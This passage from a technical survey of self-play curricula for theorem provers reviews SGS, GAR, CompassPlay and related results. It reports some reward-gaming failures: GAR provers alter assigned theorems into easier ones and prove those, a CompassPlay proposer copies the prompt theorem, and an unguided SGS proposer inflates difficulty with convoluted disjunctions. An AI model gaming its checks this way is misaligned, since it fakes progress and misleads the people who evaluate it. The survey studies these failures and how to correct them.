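$$R_{\text{guide}}=\max\big(0,\ \text{relevance}+(2-\text{complexity})+(1-\text{redundancy})\big)$$

except that a complexity of 3 or 4 makes it zero. Suppose a theorem has a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no unnecessary premises. Its score is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the proposer earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5, which the algorithm then rescales within the batch. A clean copy of the target gets no points for relevance but still scores 3. It usually earns nothing, though, because the solver can't yet prove the target.

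The guide's weights stay frozen during self-play. Bailey and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 2,048 examples, because the original model produced a readable score only 55% of the time. To write the rubric, they looked for flaws in the new theorems during a long test run and added instructions to give theorems with those flaws lower scores. People had therefore already identified much of what the guide had to detect.

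For comparison, Bailey and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on the targets alone. They tuned three algorithms and chose the best, which trains the solver exactly as in step 4. To estimate where each run would level off, they fitted the curve

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where *C* is the number of attempts so far, *R* is the share of targets proved at least once, and *A* is the ceiling. *R*₀ is the starting share, *C*_mid is the midpoint of the curve and *B* sets how quickly it flattens.

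SGS had an estimated ceiling of 67.1%, 7% higher than that of reinforcement learning alone. Its actual score passed the estimated ceiling of reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds, so the advantage doesn't depend on extrapolating the SGS curve. After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proves with four attempts at each. SGS also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that reinforcement learning never proved, but it made 8 million attempts, twice as many as the baseline.

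These scores are from the training problems. They show that SGS can get past a plateau on a chosen set of targets, which was its purpose, but they don't measure how well the solver does on other theorems.

### What each part of SGS contributes

Bailey and colleagues repeated the experiment with one part changed at a time, except that removing the targets from the proposer's prompt also meant removing the guide:

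| Version | New theorems | Targets proved |
|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | About as simple as the targets | Ceiling of 67.1% |
| No guide | Long and convoluted | Ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Soon too easy for the solver | More than reinforcement learning alone, fewer than without the guide |
| No targets in the prompt and no guide | Often difficult, but no help with the targets | No more than reinforcement learning alone |
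| Solver trained with CISPO | Solved always or never | About the same as CISPO alone |

Without the guide, over 80% of the new theorems ended up with conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10% of the targets. Their conclusions were on average nearly ten times as long as the targets'. Such a theorem is true if any of its parts is true, so the solver has to work out which part to prove. Adding parts can therefore lower the solve rate without introducing any new mathematics. Full SGS avoided this. For one target about a triangle, it proposed a version that assumed an order for the lengths of the sides, which is a natural first case to prove.

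The proposer without a guide produced more theorems that the solver could train on, so anyone who judged the schedule by how many problems it supplied at a suitable solve rate would have preferred the worse version.

The guide's effect on the ceiling is less certain. It raised the estimated ceiling by 1.6 points. Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, the standard deviation they found when they refitted the main run's curve to random halves of its data. If the curve without the guide is equally uncertain, the standard deviation of the difference is about 1.6 points, as large as the gain. That figure doesn't include variation between training runs. However, full SGS had proved more targets than the run without the guide at every point in training, and that comparison doesn't depend on the fit. The guide clearly keeps the theorems simple, but it may add only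 a little to the number of targets proved.

Showing the proposer an unproved target seems to matter much more. The run without targets is best compared with the run that lacked only the guide, which did substantially better than reinforcement learning. The run without targets did no better than reinforcement learning.

A frozen proposer still receives the remaining targets as input, so its theorems help at first. But the solver soon learns to reliably prove the kind of theorem the proposer writes, and fewer of the new theorems are useful. Once none are, SGS is equivalent to reinforcement learning on only the targets.

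The solver can also stall the proposer. CISPO, like GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem, and in this experiment it made the solver's entropy collapse. Solve rates then clustered at 0 and 1, so the proposer received no reward and learned nothing. Bailey and colleagues think CISPO could work with an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, but they did not test this.

### Training a problem composer and a prover together

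Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *GAR*, trained a proposer without a list of targets. Their composer takes two problems from a collection of 793,243 and combines them into a harder one in ordinary language. Another model translates the result into Lean, and the prover makes 16 attempts. If *p* is the share that succeed, the composer's reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}(1-p)(1-m)&\text{if }p>0\\0&\text{if }p=0\end{cases}$$

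where *m* is the share of attempts in which the prover changed the theorem it was supposed to prove. The prover trains only on theorems with a solve rate above 0 and no higher than one half, and it earns only half the usual reward for a proof of an altered theorem.

These penalties discourage provers that can correct themselves from rewriting a theorem into an easier one and proving that instead. The share of theorems that the prover altered at least once rose from 43% to 74% in four rounds without the penalties, but stayed below 40% with them.

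The composer did make harder problems. In samples of 50 theorems per round, the original prover's success rate fell from 29% to 8%, while the trained prover's rate stayed above 20%. Wang and colleagues then tested several versions on MiniF2F, a benchmark of 244 theorems. These are the shares that Goedel-Prover-V2-8B proved within 32 attempts:

| Training | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 77.9% |
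| GRPO on existing problems | 77.5% |
| GAR with a frozen composer | 77.9% |
| GAR with a composer that rewrites one problem at a time | 75.4% |
| Full GAR | 80.3% |

Only the full method helped, but it gained only six theorems after three rounds of training. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B gained nine on the same benchmark and six on ProofNet, a set of 186 undergraduate theorems, so chance is a less likely explanation.

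A frozen proposer helped in SGS, but a frozen composer gave no benefit in GAR. One difference is that the SGS proposer receives only theorems the solver hasn't proved, so its problems change somewhat even if its weights don't. GAR's composer combines problems at random, and only training can adapt it to the prover.

### When equally hard problems differ in value

Two problems with the same solve rate may teach very different things. *CompassPlay* (2026) therefore rewards the proposer for problems that should move the solver in a useful direction. Let *g*(*x*) be the gradient of the solver's loss on a verified solution to a new problem *x*, and let *g*_ref be the gradient of its loss on a set of reference problems. For a small step of size η on the new problem, the reference loss falls by about η⟨*g*(*x*), *g*_ref⟩. That number can also be large just because *g*(*x*) is long, so the reward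 uses only the angle between the two:

$$r(x)=\frac{\langle g(x),g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

The first test used the loop from *Absolute Zero* (2025), in which a 7-billion-parameter model sets and solves coding tasks. Its usual reward is 1 − *p* for tasks the solver sometimes solves. The reference set was 32 maths problems that the proposer never saw:

| Training | Coding average | Maths average |
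|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Solver only | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Solver, and proposer rewarded for difficulty | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Solver, and proposer rewarded for gradient direction | 58.4% | 50.4% |

The last two rows are averages of three runs. The coding gain is fairly convincing, but the maths scores in the last row had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across runs. Perhaps more strikingly, the difficulty reward added only two points on coding and nothing on maths compared with a single run that trained only the solver.

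CompassPlay also used the 3,323 theorems from SGS. This time, the proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the reference gradient came from that proof. By round 75, the proposer had learned to copy, and 96% of the new theorems that qualified for a reward were near copies of the theorem in the prompt, often with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying. The revised method matched the result that a difficulty reward reached after 150 rounds, using 40% fewer GPU-hours, but each method was run only once.

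Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, give a more general account. They argue that self-play plateaus when it keeps producing data without producing more structure that the current model can learn. To define this, they look for the model *P* that gives the shortest total description of some data *X*:

$$\min_{P}\;\Big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\big[\log\tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}$$

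The minimum is taken only over models within a given limit on size and computation. The length of the best model, |*P*|, counts as learnable information, and the other term measures what still looks random. Both terms are small for a page of zeros. For a page of random digits, |*P*| is small and the other term is large. A page of solved equations follows rules that the model can store, so |*P*| is larger. Useful training data must therefore be neither trivial nor patternless for the model that learns from it.

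Liu and colleagues estimate learnable information by training a model on the data. For each token, they subtract the loss at the end of training from the loss when the model first saw it, then add up the differences. A token whose loss fell from 5 bits to 2 adds 3 bits to the total. In small experiments with coding tasks, working out a program from its inputs and outputs offered far more learnable information than predicting an output or finding an input. During self-play, the amount of learnable information fluctuated sharply when it should have risen.

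This explains how a schedule can raise difficulty without teaching anything new. The convoluted theorems in SGS may be an example, though nobody has measured them this way. The estimate requires a training run, so it is not yet a practical way to choose problems. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the measure is new and that it counts all structure, including structure that doesn't help with the task.

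### How far a proposer can lead

Even a well-chosen sequence of problems can only lead to theorems that are reachable from earlier ones. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) represents this as a graph that connects two theorems only if every prover under consideration has nearly the same success rate on both. The proposer takes a random walk from known theorems to their neighbours, and the prover trains on the theorems the proposer finds.

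Their main result depends on a connectivity condition. For a simple random walk, it says that there is a constant κ such that every finite set of theorems *A* satisfies

$$\kappa\,|\partial A|\ \ge\ \deg(A)$$

where |∂*A*| is the number of lines leading out of the set, and deg(*A*) adds up the number of lines at each theorem in it. In other words, a fixed share of the connections must always lead to something new, however much the prover already knows. If the prover's training error is also low enough, the number of theorems it can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

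The condition excludes an endless chain of theorems but allows an endlessly branching tree in which each theorem connects to three others. In the chain, a block *A* of *n* neighbouring theorems has deg(*A*) = 2*n* but only two lines leading out, so no fixed κ works for every *n*. Ten steps from a starting theorem reach at most 21 theorems. In the tree, a connected set *A* of *n* theorems has deg(*A*) = 3*n* and *n* + 2 lines leading out, so κ = 3 is enough. Ten steps can reach 3,070 theorems.

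Chen and Li note that fast growth doesn't guarantee variety, because the new theorems might all be increasingly elaborate arithmetic. So they also count the theorems within a few steps of those the prover has learned. Two provers that have each learned six theorems can differ greatly on this measure if one's theorems all come from a single cluster and the other's come from two.

The theory assumes that the proposer can find a theorem's neighbours, which is much of what systems such as SGS try to learn. It is also unclear whether real mathematics satisfies the condition. Still, the theory separates two causes of a plateau. The proposer may fail to find the next useful problem, or too few such problems may exist next to what the solver already knows.

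### A schedule that failed in both directions

*When Can a Model Write Its Own Curriculum?* (Allen and Stäblein, a 2026 Stanford student project) documents how such a loop goes wrong. Two copies of a half-billion-parameter model set and solved Countdown problems, in which the solver must combine given numbers to reach a target. A program checked the answers and whether each problem was solvable.

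In one run, the proposer had a high learning rate and a weak KL penalty, and it earned a reward only if the solve rate was between 5% and 75%. It drifted toward easy problems until the solver solved nearly all of them. Its reward then fell to zero, so it had no signal to move it back toward harder problems. Of the 50 test problems, the solver failed all 16 attempts on 19 and succeeded on at least 12 attempts on another 19.

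A second run had a tenth of that learning rate, a KL penalty 20 times as strong, and a reward of

$$r=\max\big(0,\;1-2.5\,|p-0.4|\big)$$

Half of the solver's problems now came from a fixed dataset. This time the proposer's problems were too hard. The solver's average success rate on the usable ones was 17%, far below the target of 40%.

A bug made this worse. The number of new problems in a batch had to be a multiple of eight, and the code rounded down. If the proposer wrote seven solvable problems, the code discarded all seven, so the proposer received no reward on 71% of steps. Allen and Stäblein fixed this by filling the gaps with problems from the dataset. The solve rate then rose to around its target, but the final model got worse:

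| Training | Solved on a single attempt |
|---|---|
| None beyond imitation of examples | 24.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on the fixed dataset | 54.7% |
| Self-play with the bug | 51.5% |
| Self-play with the bug fixed | 45.5% |

The repaired run also collapsed for about 25 steps, and its score comes from a checkpoint before the collapse. The run with the bug used about a sixth as many training samples as ordinary reinforcement learning, but its proposer was inactive most of the time, so the schedule probably doesn't explain the smaller sample count.

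The order of the last three rows is uncertain because there were only 50 test problems, each version was run once, and the model was very small. The two directions of failure can't be attributed to the learning rate alone, because the reward and the data also changed. The bug is the most useful finding. Training looked fine, but the schedule was mostly switched off, and this was visible only in a log of how many valid problems reached the solver.

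Writing solvable problems may have been too difficult for this model. Even after supervised training on about 400,000 examples, only about 20% of the problems it wrote had a solution, though nearly all were in the right format.

### Choosing solutions for a verifier

The solutions a verifier is trained to judge are also a curriculum. If the verifier is trained with GRPO, it gets no update from solutions it always judges correctly or always judges incorrectly.

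Keeping only solutions of medium difficulty, as is usually done with problems, would be a mistake when training a verifier. A solver loses little by skipping a problem it can't solve yet, because it can return to the problem later. But if a verifier always accepts a certain kind of wrong solution, the generator is already being rewarded for it, and the rule would remove those examples from the verifier's training. Training the verifier directly on labels avoids this, because the usual log loss gives the largest updates for the most confident mistakes.

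Labels are also harder to get. Lean checks difficult proofs as reliably as easy ones, but in proofs written in ordinary language, experts and labelling models are most likely to miss the subtle errors. A schedule that gives the verifier increasingly subtle errors may therefore also give it worse labels, much as R-Zero's labels got worse when its questions got harder. Liu and colleagues consider verifier rewards harder to design than proposer rewards. Most self-improving systems base verifier rewards on the model's own consistency or confidence, and neither guarantees that the verifier improves.

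Researchers have studied which problems a solver should see far more than which solutions a verifier should see. The experiments described earlier compared balanced with unbalanced sets of right and wrong solutions, and new solutions with old ones. The order in which a verifier sees solutions has received even less attention. Comparing alternating phases with a verification-first schedule tests when a model should learn to verify, but not whether it should see obvious errors before subtle ones. A simple experiment would train two verifiers on the same labelled solutions, one from obvious to subtle errors and one in random order, then test both against a generator that keeps learning.
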